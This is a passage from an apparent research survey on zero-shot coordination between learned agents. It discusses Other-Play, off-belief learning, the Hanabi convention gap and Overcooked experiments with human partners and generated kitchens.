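where Dᵢ is designer i's version of the game and fᵢ* translates the trained policies back into the original labels.

Other-Play does not always solve this problem. Treutlein and colleagues show why with a game of two levers and two rounds, in which a match scores 1, a mismatch scores -1, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. The players can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching levers. If they do not match, they guess again.

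Both policies are optimal under Other-Play and earn 0.5 on average, because half of all pairs match by luck in the first round and then match again in the second. But when an agent that repeats meets one that switches, a lucky match is always followed by a mismatch, and the average falls to −0.5. If training produces the two policies equally often, the overall average is 0, no better than guessing in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues found that training did produce both about equally. They suggest that the same problem may explain the gap of about eight points between Other-Play's self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi.

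The original proof that Other-Play is optimal assumed that only one policy could be best. This is sometimes true. With ten levers instead of two, repeating is the only good choice after a match, because players who switched would have nine other levers to choose from.

To repair the flaw, Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function that ranks the best policies independently of labels. Each designer trains several policies, up to 32 in the experiments, and keeps the one ranked highest by a neural network whose random weights all designers share. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method is optimal for label-free coordination. In both of their test games, the method brought cross-play scores close to the best possible.

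They do not regard this as a success. Designers who share a random network share an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. Their other test game shows the difficulty more clearly. The players have slightly different roles, so after a mismatch the best policies under Other-Play have one particular player change levers while the other stays. Which player changes is arbitrary, and Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random. But choosing at random scores lower on the measure they had just defined, so no optimal solution would learn it. The measure therefore has the same kind of fault as the self-play score, because it ranks the more sensible policy below an arbitrary one.

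They propose instead that designers share only high-level ideas, without code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave a formal definition to later work.

### Learning which relabellings matter

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, address a different limitation of Other-Play, which is that someone must know the symmetries in advance. They treat the set of relabellings as a choice about which partners an agent should prepare for. If the set contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, Other-Play is the same as self-play. If it contains every possible transformation of policies, most of the partners are hopeless and the agent learns to play with someone who acts at random. In the lever game, the agent chooses a 1.0 lever at both extremes, because it earns more than the safe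 0.9 lever with an exact copy (1.0 against 0.9) and with a random partner (0.1 against 0.09).

Their proposal lies in between. Let Π* be the set of policies that do best in self-play, among those that still try every action but favour the ones with higher expected returns. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of actions and observations that always turns one of these policies into another:

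$$\Phi^{\mathrm{ER}}=\{\phi:\ \phi(\pi)\in\Pi^{*}\ \text{for every}\ \pi\in\Pi^{*}\}$$

Every ordinary symmetry meets this condition, but so do some relabellings that alter the rules. In one small example, two players earn a reward by both choosing the same one of two actions. Matching on one action gives the reward immediately, and matching on the other gives the same reward a step later. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not an ordinary symmetry, yet it turns one good convention into an equally good one. Agents from separate runs could easily settle on different actions, and ordinary Other-Play would not prepare them for this.

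An agent can also learn these relabellings. It trains several self-play policies, freezes them, and searches for relabellings that preserve their returns. It then trains with Other-Play on the ones it finds. In Hanabi, Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings had an average cross-play score of 21.64, compared with 8.61 with all 120 rearrangements of the colours.

The gain was less impressive in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. The agents' average score with unfamiliar partners (cross-play) rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but their score with the partners they trained with (self-play) fell from about 162 to 28.

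In the original lever game, the wider set should add nothing, because a relabelling that moved the 0.9 lever would turn one of the nine best self-play policies into a worse one. It also doesn't help in the game with two levers and two rounds. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that no relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so an agent that has learned one of these policies still never trains with a partner that uses the other.

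## Hanabi: hints that only the training partner understands

Hanabi is a better test than the lever game of whether an agent's skill carries over to a new partner, because scoring well requires counting cards, remembering hints and planning ahead.

### How the game works

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. Together the players build one stack for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Every card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25.

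On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or successfully playing a 5. If a player plays a card that does not fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it loses the third. Under the usual scoring, the team then gets zero points, however many cards it has played.

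Hints are scarce, so strong players use them to convey more than their literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* gives the example of partners who agree to reveal a card's colour only when the card is playable, so that "green" also means "play this".

### Four methods with the same self-play score

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. All four methods used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the best reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Some added an auxiliary task (AUX), in which the network also predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. Some added Other-Play, which here means that each agent sees the five colours randomly shuffled.

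| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. This is unlike the lever game, where self-play ranked the best choice for strangers last. In Hanabi, policies that work with strangers trained with the same method do about as well in self-play as policies that do not. The problem therefore seems to be mostly underspecification, since the training score gives little reason to prefer either kind of policy.

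When each was added alone, the auxiliary task also improved cross-play more than Other-Play did, even though it does nothing to vary the partner. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what the rules reveal and on confident predictions. With Other-Play, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, while agents with larger networks developed more varied strategies and did worse together.

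### One misread hint

Hu and colleagues recorded how often each agent responded to a given hint with a given move. From these frequencies, they found the misread hint mentioned earlier, which one SAD agent used to mean "discard your first card" and its partner treated as "play your second card".

Suppose the first agent sees that its partner's first card is useless, and hints the fifth colour. A copy of the agent would discard the card, which recovers the token used for the hint. The stranger instead plays its second card, which the first agent did not mean to recommend. If that card does not fit, the team loses a life, and the useless card is still in the stranger's hand. The first agent might then repeat the hint, and two more such mistakes would end the game.

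Both agents correctly understand the hint's literal meaning, which is which cards have the fifth colour, and each makes a move that would be sensible under its own convention. The score alone would not show this, because a team that loses its third life gets zero whether it misread a few hints or played at random throughout.

Other-Play removes codes that depend on specific colours, but not codes that treat all colours alike, because reshuffling the colours leaves those unchanged. For example, the agent that scored worst when paired with the best SAD + Other-Play agent took any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

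### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best SAD + AUX + Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent from an earlier study, in random order and without any information about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent.

People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 85% with the self-play agent. Teams in this test kept their points even if they ran out of lives. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three, which is fairly convincing for such a small sample.

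The self-play agent was a good partner by the usual test. Hu and colleagues had chosen it for its cross-play score, and it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, compared with 23.99 with itself. Good cross-play therefore did not guarantee success with people.

One likely reason is that agents from separate runs can share a bias. Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently learn to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. *Off-Belief Learning* tested a later set of these agents with two artificial partners, Rank Bot, which is itself an Other-Play agent, and Color Bot, which had an extra reward for colour hints early in training. The agents averaged 22.81 points with Rank Bot and 4.05 with Color Bot. If a learning method favours one convention, as training favoured one goal in CoinRun, cross-play between its own agents will not reveal that they fail with partners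 who use another convention.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* instead controls what an agent may infer from its partner's past moves, so that separate training runs don't produce different arbitrary codes.

The method starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. The new policy, π₁, interprets every past move as if π₀ had made it, but expects everyone to follow π₁ from now on. If τⁱ is everything player i has seen and done, the value of its position is

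$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

Here B is the player's belief about the full history of the game, including the hidden cards, and V^{π₁} is the team's expected score if all players use π₁ from that point on.

A random player hints "green" regardless of whether a card is playable, so an agent that assumes a random partner learns essentially only which cards are green. In this grounded play, the agent can still give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts they reveal.

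A small game in the same paper shows why agents need different assumptions about past and future actions. Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light at no penalty, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for 0.5. Self-play agents use the light as a code, and in cross-play about half the pairs earn 10 points and the other half lose 10. An agent trained to play with a random partner ends the game at once, because a random Bob would not use the information she gave him. With off-belief learning, Alice removes the barrier and Bob guesses correctly, which earns 5 points in both self-play and cross-play.

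In Hanabi, the procedure has these steps:

1. Train a network on games between random players to predict a player's own hidden cards.
2. When the agent makes a move in training, draw a hypothetical hand from that network's predictions.
3. Simulate the move and the partner's reply with the hypothetical hand, and learn from this outcome instead of the real one.
4. Repeat the process with the trained agent as the new π₀, to produce the next level.

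The third step keeps private codes from forming. If the partner hinted blue because the first card was playable, the hypothetical hand still has blue cards in the right places, but its first card may not be playable, so the agent can't benefit from the hint's private meaning. The second-level agent can infer more because it interprets past moves as the first-level agent's, and that agent shares useful facts on purpose. Each later agent builds on the previous one in the same way.

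*Off-Belief Learning* proves that, for a fixed setting of the policy's randomness, a given π₀ leads to a single π₁. Separate runs should therefore agree, and they very nearly do. In the table below, Clone Bot is a network that imitates moves from human games on an online platform.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
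| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

An agent with no conventions can score almost 21 points. Conventions add only about three points when teammates share them, and can lose a team nearly all its points when they don't. The higher levels gain those three points without losing compatibility, because every run builds its conventions from the same starting point.

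Off-belief learning is identical to self-play in a game with one simultaneous choice, because there are no past moves to interpret, so it would not solve the lever game. In Hanabi, the scores of agents trained with it level off at about 17 when they play with Clone Bot, well below their scores with each other.

### Measuring conventions directly

A drop in cross-play does not reveal which conventions are incompatible or how often the agents use them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more direct measure. Each time a player plays a card, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. They then compare these predictions with what happened. If play i has predicted failure probability p̂ᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 when it fails and 0 when it succeeds, the gap over N plays is

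$$\text{convention gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

In their worked example, a player knows that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played successfully. Given the cards the player can see, the unknown card could be any of eight remaining cards, three of which are playable, so the predicted probability of failure is 5/8. If a player regularly makes such plays and seldom fails, the partner's choice of hints must be conveying more than their literal content.

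Fukushima and colleagues prove that over many games the gap is zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what has happened in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal effect. A gap is evidence of extra information, but it doesn't prove there is a convention, since a partner who prefers to hint playable cards also produces a gap. An agent that plays only cards it is certain of has a gap of zero, whatever its partner's hints are meant to convey.

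The gap between predicted and actual failure rates rose with every level of off-belief learning, from +1.57 percentage points at level 1 to +12.40 at level 2 and +21.68 at level 5. Level 5 is among the released agents but not in the original results. Level 1 agents chose plays with an average predicted failure rate of 7.8% and failed 6.3% of the time. Level 5 agents chose plays with a predicted rate of 24.1% but failed only 2.4% of the time. Higher-level agents make plays that look riskier, but these nearly always succeed with a partner of the same level.

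The gap for pairs of people was +26.16, from 425 games on a public website, hanab.live. The site's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so these games are not typical of human play. A larger gap also does not mean better play. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that level 5 averages 24.16 points and the people in these games 18.52. People use a kind of convention that the agents almost never use, in which a hint about one card means the partner should play another. In one such situation, the play had a 69.6% chance of failing based on the hint's literal meaning alone, but people failed only 5.7% of the time.

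People also depend on their partners. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games that people played with three rule-based programs. The literal risk of the cards people chose was similar with all three, between 38% and 41%, but they failed 14.4% of the time with a program that chose its hints by reasoning about intentions and 34.4% with one that did not. This difference also held among people who had played with both programs. So people, much like the agents, seem to keep taking similar risks when their partner's hints no longer support them.

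### Blocking a convention

Three quarters of level 5's gap comes from playing a card immediately after the partner has hinted its colour. These plays have a literal failure rate of 41.1% and an actual failure rate of 0.8%. The higher levels have learned, roughly, that a colour hint means "play this card".

Fukushima and Puphal tested how much the agents depend on this rule by blocking it. Whenever an agent was about to make such a play, they substituted its next-best move, without retraining the agent. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the convention largely survived because the agents often played the same cards a turn later. When Fukushima and Puphal forbade agents from ever playing a card after colour hints alone, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to +3.5.

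They also blocked narrower situations one at a time and compared the drop in score with the drop from blocking equally many plays at random. Blocking the most important situation lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. Blocking the top eight together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the eight separate drops add up to 0.77. The agents can evidently express much the same meaning in several ways, and their score falls a lot only when several are blocked at once. A designer therefore could not remove this kind of convention by finding and deleting a single faulty rule.

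### Misreading or loss of skill

An agent that fails with unfamiliar partners may still play well but misread them, or it may no longer play well at all. There is evidence for both explanations.

The clearest case of misreading comes from pairing different levels of off-belief agents. Level 1 agents give hints only to share facts, not to tell a partner to play a card. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, level 5 kept playing cards right after colour hints, and 13.3% of those plays failed, compared with about 1% in self-play. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself. Much of the loss therefore comes from the one situation where the two levels interpret a hint differently, and the pair still plays fairly well. This is a mild case because each level builds on the one below, a common basis that SAD agents from separate runs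 lack.

The best evidence for a loss of skill comes from k-level reasoning, a method that trains a series of agents, which Hu and colleagues had tried without success. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) examined how such agents fail. A level-5 agent lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the level-4 agent it had trained with, and in 19.8% of games with level-4 agents from other training runs, although the second figure varied greatly between pairings.

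In more than 90% of the games lost this way, the agent had estimated a positive value for the play that lost the last life and negative values for the safe alternatives, discarding and hinting. Cui and colleagues call these values "clearly nonsensical" and take them as a sign that the agent was in situations unlike those it had trained on. The positive value alone could also result from a misreading, since an agent that mistakes a card for a playable one should assign a positive value to playing it. The negative values are harder to explain that way, because neither a hint nor a discard can immediately lose a life.

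The two kinds of failure probably occur together. A misread hint loses the team a life, and after two such mistakes the agent is in a position it seldom reached with its training partner, so its judgement may be poor. An agent could therefore start a game with its skills intact and lose them partway through. It is unknown how much of SAD's low cross-play score comes from each kind of failure. One test would be to translate one agent's colour hints into the other's code. If the score recovered, that would show that the agents already had the skill to play well together.

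Retraining is also relevant evidence, because Shah and colleagues' definition of capability allows for some quick tuning. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) fine-tuned Hanabi agents with a range of unfamiliar partners and found that even the best methods needed millions of interactions to adapt well. The relevant comparison is with an untrained network learning to play with the same partner, which might need far more. Agents trained by a simple method, independent Q-learning, adapted to some partners as quickly as off-belief agents did, which suggests that playing well with unfamiliar partners at first and adapting to them quickly are different abilities.

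Adaptation can be much faster if the agent already has several policies to draw on. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022), an agent adjusted its strategy while playing repeatedly with a partner whose policy was not among those it knew. Over four games, it came close to the best score any of its own policies could achieve with that partner. This suggests that an agent with several policies can retain useful skill when its partner changes, but a single self-play agent has only one policy.

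### Human proxies

Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use programs that imitate them, such as Clone Bot. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) turned this approach into a public benchmark, AH2AC2, which builds human proxies from a large collection of human games and ranks agents by their mean and median scores when playing with the proxies. It finds that coordinating with the proxies is still difficult, particularly for methods allowed only limited human data, and acknowledges that the proxies still need to be validated in games with real people.

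Fukushima and Puphal give a reason to take that caveat seriously. They trained their own clone on 1,700 of the benchmark's openly released games and measured its plays alongside a level-5 partner. The clone had learned the common rule about colour hints, with a gap of about +60 points in the main situation where the rule applies. But where a colour hint about one card should prompt the play of another, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. The clone had also copied the move of playing its newest card without a hint about it, but had not learned when people do this, and those plays failed 95.5% of the time.

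The benchmark's own proxies learned from 147,621 games and trained further through self-play, so they may well be better. A clone of level 5 also became more faithful as its training data grew. Still, an agent could score well with a proxy that lacks the rarer human conventions and then do worse with the people it was meant to play with.

### Feedback, goals and missing partners

The reward in Hanabi is sound, since it counts the cards a team has successfully played. SAD meets the designers' goal if they want a strong team of copies. If they want an agent that plays well with strangers, training never measured that ability, although the similar self-play scores suggest that training did not strongly penalize it either. The case for misspecification is therefore weaker than in the lever game.

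The goal the agent pursues with a stranger is harder to identify. One candidate is "score points with a copy of yourself", because the agent makes the moves that would suit a copy. This goal takes skill to achieve, as a broken agent could not score 24 points with its copy. But a stranger is not a copy, so the agent does not achieve this goal either, whereas the CoinRun agent does reach the end of the level.

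It seems at least as natural to say that the agent is still trying to score points but has a false belief about what its partner's hints mean. The success of off-belief learning somewhat supports this description. The method changes what agents assume about past moves but not the reward, and cross-play scores then rise almost to the level of self-play. This evidence isn't decisive, because the method trains new agents and does not correct the beliefs of existing ones.

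SAD's training included no partner who used the same hints differently. Reshuffling the colours adds some partners who do, but none who prefers colour hints to rank hints, as the low scores with Color Bot show. Cui and colleagues found another source of variety almost by accident when they trained all the levels of k-level reasoning at the same time, partly to save time. Each agent's partner was still learning, and playing with its changing versions prepared the agent for partners it had never met. Level-5 agents trained this way lost all their lives in only 0.6% of games with level-4 agents from other runs, and their cross-play score rose from 17.17 to 22.14.

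## Overcooked: new partners, new kitchens and people

Overcooked is a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Its conventions concern who does which job and who walks which way, because unlike Hanabi it has no hidden cards or hints to misread. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version to test whether agents that train with themselves can work with people (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019).

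Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a player can move one square, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of it. The study used five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a separate area, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving.
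- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, in which players who walk in opposite directions block each other.
- Forced Coordination separates the players so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a counter, where passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Players in Coordination Ring face much the same problem as the robots that must swerve left or right. Moving clockwise and moving anticlockwise work equally well, provided both players choose the same direction.

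### Agents that expect a copy of themselves

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play and others in populations of three, in which altered copies of the best agent periodically replaced the worst. They also collected about 16 games between people in each kitchen, divided them into two sets, and trained a network on each set to imitate the players' moves. They then trained another agent, which I will call human-aware, with one imitator as its partner, and used the other imitator in place of a person when they tested all the agents.

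The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even the imitator. The human-aware agent did much better. Because the stand-in played imperfectly, which lowers any partner's score, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with it to see what score was achievable. The self-play agents fell far short of that score too.

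They argue that a self-play agent acts as if its partner will play like a copy of itself. This is harmless in a competitive game. In their example, an agent makes the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, it makes the move that should lead to 8 points, but gets 1, the worst possible result, when its partner blunders. They also found that the self-play agents' policies predicted real people's moves poorly, while the imitators' policies predicted them reasonably well.

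Another agent in the study, a planner, literally expects certain behavior from its partner, whereas the word applies only loosely to a network that makes no separate forecast. The planner computes the best joint plan for both players, makes its own first move, and plans again after seeing the partner's move. With a copy of itself it outscored the learned agents, but with the stand-in its score dropped drastically, apparently in large part because it expected the partner to move faster. Planning with an accurate model of the stand-in restored much of the score. Neither lost skill nor a wrongly learned goal explains the drop, because the planner can work out what to do from any position and its designers wrote its goal in directly. A false assumption about the partner can evidently cause this kind of failure by itself.

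### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of those two in the remaining kitchens. The overall advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers had excluded 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

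In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agent used only the top pot, while people used both. It would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, agents usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, they carried soup along one fixed path even when someone was standing in it and another path was only one step longer.

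People learned to work around these habits, but the stand-in could not. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is why the agents differed less with people than in simulation. They present these observations as speculation, but later measurements support some of them.

### Training with half-trained partners

The human-aware agent needs recordings of people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to do without them by giving the agent a wider range of artificial partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

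1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, and save each one before training, halfway to its final score and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 versions and train a new agent to play well with all of them.

The separate runs differ in their conventions, and the saved versions differ in skill. Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent can adapt.

The table shows the average number of soups per game with three kinds of test partner, in kitchens modelled on the original five. The human stand-in is again an imitator, and the mixed group contains self-play agents of varying design and skill.

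| Training partners | Human stand-in | Mixed self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three stages, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The results with untrained and mixed partners are less impressive than they look, because training included partners of the same kinds. The human stand-in is a better test, and adding half-trained and untrained partners to training more than doubled the score with it. Adding them also helped more than increasing the number of agents. Training with only four self-play agents, each saved at three stages, gave a score of 8.4, compared with 4.7 for training with 32 fully trained ones.

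Fixed strangers can teach an agent to adapt if it has time to do so during the game. In Overcooked, an agent can watch which way its partner walks and go the same way. This isn't possible in the lever game, where the players choose once and at the same time, and where adding fixed strangers never made the safe lever the better choice.

114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play, population or human-aware agents (p < 0.001 in each comparison). Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner, though only narrowly over the human-aware agent (p = 0.047).

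In kitchens with two pots, Strouse and colleagues scored players' preference for one pot from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot used). People scored 0.14 and the fictitious co-play agent 0.11, while every other agent strongly preferred a single pot. People also seldom moved. Self-play and population training rarely include partners who move so little, but training with imitators or half-trained agents does.

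### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

All these agents trained and played in the same five kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had wondered in 2019 whether an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens would have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the ones people use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested a version of this idea. Their agent trains only with itself, but in a new kitchen each time. If S is the team's score and M the range of kitchens, training maximizes

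$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim M}\left[S(\pi,\pi,m)\right]$$

The first test was a small game, the Dual Destination problem, in which two agents on a grid must go to different green squares. In the fixed version, each agent starts equally far from both squares, so a self-play pair settles on who goes where. An agent that always responded correctly to its partner would lose 1 point on each of the 3 steps it spent walking and then gain 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for a total of 191 out of a possible 200, or 0.955. Cross-environment agents from separate runs scored 0.931 together, although they had trained on varied starting positions and goals that excluded this arrangement. Self-play agents trained on the fixed version did badly with new partners. Fictitious co-play agents did better with new partners in that version, but failed when the squares moved.

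Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. They trained every method for 3 billion steps and kept the original five kitchens out of the cross-environment agents' training. In cross-play on those five, the cross-environment agents still beat agents that had trained in the kitchen being tested, including fictitious co-play agents. On 100 other kitchens that were new to every method, fictitious co-play and E3T both scored zero. E3T is a strong single-kitchen method that adds random moves to the partner's play and trains a network to predict what the partner will do.

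Cross-play can hide a habit that every run shares, as it did in Hanabi. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained with different methods, and the cross-environment agents still did well.

When playing with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. Yet people rated the cross-environment agent the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it sometimes lost points by accommodating people who were playing badly. If so, the score alone is not a very good measure of whether an agent is doing what its designers want.

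### Varying both

Cross-Environment Co-Play trains an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several self-play agents across many generated kitchens and saved each one early, midway and late in training. They then froze six of these agents, along with their earlier versions, and used them as partners to train a new agent across the same range of kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

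A simple foraging task shows why training in varied kitchens may not be enough. Two agents move around a grid with two goal squares and earn a reward only when both stay on the same one. The researchers varied the goal positions during training and reserved some for testing. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play agents trained with fixed positions failed when the goals moved. Cross-environment agents could handle new positions, but their score dropped with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as the Cross-Environment Co-Play agents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that in this task, varied environments alone do not prevent self-play agents from forming conventions.

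In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues' new agent had the best average cross-play score on the five original kitchens, again without having trained in them. On 100 other new kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed and the new agent outscored the cross-environment agent. In a test with 73 people, each person played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the others, and people found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way. The six agents did not include E3T, which did best in the earlier test with people, so it is unclear whether the new agent would beat it.

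It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the partners. The new agent also differs from the cross-environment agent in its prediction task, and removing that task clearly lowered its cross-play score. But the new agent does seem to have learned something from its varied partners. A simple classifier could tell from its internal activity whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, while the same kind of classifier did not work on the cross-environment agent. In one situation, the new agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained. If its partner was poorly trained, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

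However, more varied training partners do not always produce a better agent. CoMeDi is a method that deliberately seeks incompatible conventions, and its partners averaged 0.429 on a statistical measure of how differently partners act in the same situation. The partners in Cross-Environment Co-Play scored 0.299, yet its agent did better with people.

### Why varied kitchens help but leave some conventions

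Both findings can be true, since training in varied kitchens can make agents much better with new partners without making them fully compatible. Zhang and colleagues found conventions even among self-play agents that had trained across many kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some of these agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. On average over the five kitchens, these agents differed from each other about as much as the agents used in fictitious co-play did, though each of those had trained in only one kitchen.

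A likely explanation is that changing the kitchen removes only habits tied to a particular place. "Use the top pot" stops working when the top pot is far away or missing, so the agent has to learn something more general, such as using whichever pot is convenient. But "when two goals are equally good, meet at the left one" works wherever the goals are. An agent from another training run could learn to meet at the right one, and moving the goals would not push either agent to change. This resembles Hanabi, where shuffling the colours removed codes for particular colours but not codes that treated all colours alike.

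A rough calculation shows how this could produce both results. Suppose that in a share c of situations the layout makes one joint choice clearly best, and that in the rest there are two equally good ones. Agents that have learned to follow the layout, but break ties by arbitrary rules, would agree with a stranger in

$$c+\frac{1-c}{2}=\frac{1+c}{2}$$

of situations. This is 0.9 if c is 0.8, but only 0.5 if c is 0. The cross-environment agents' relative score in the foraging task was also about half, which would fit a task where most choices are ties, though other explanations are possible. In the Dual Destination problem, by contrast, randomizing the positions often puts a different square closest to each agent, so "take the nearest one" is a sensible rule that separate runs can share.

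### Freezing or playing half of a plan

An agent that stands still may have stopped functioning, or it may still be playing a role that its partner does not complement. The two can look the same, but only an agent that is waiting or blocked should resume its work once the partner does the missing half.

By this test, most of the behaviour recorded with new partners in familiar kitchens looks like a mismatch of roles. The agents in Coordination Ring kept pushing forward until the person moved. One participant told Strouse and colleagues that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The agent that waited at the top pot had a sensible next move if the person had taken the soup. People also learned to work around the agents, which suggests that the agents still had their skills, since adapting to a partner that can no longer cook would help little.

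Freezing was clearer when Carroll and colleagues gave a planner one imitator as its model of the partner and paired it with the other. The two often repeated the same moves until the game ended, because both chose their moves without randomness and nothing broke the loop. The imitators also sometimes got stuck by themselves, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in one place.

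The score of 1.0 with untrained partners, in the table above, is harder to classify. Training with less skilled partners raised it to 8.6, so the partners' weakness does not explain most of the shortfall. The agent might have been waiting for help that never came, or it might have been in situations where it could no longer act competently. Testing it with a scripted partner that stayed idle for a while and then did its share would help distinguish these explanations.

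The loss of skill is clearer when agents are placed in unfamiliar kitchens. Jha and colleagues attribute the zero scores to agents having learned sequences like "move to the third cell from the left and interact" rather than the structure of the task. Such an agent resembles the policy in Langosco and colleagues' grid world that had only memorized one route.

### What the training rewarded and what it left out

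The reward for delivering soup is correct, but self-play averages it only over games an agent plays with a copy of itself, which matters more in some kitchens than in others. In Coordination Ring, moving clockwise and moving anticlockwise score equally well, as the nine better levers did. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter scores higher than carrying them around, but it works only if the partner picks them up. A player who carries its own onions depends less on the partner, much like an agent that pulls the safe lever. So Coordination Ring looks like underspecification, while Counter Circuit also has some of the lever game's misspecification if the designers wanted an agent that could play with strangers.

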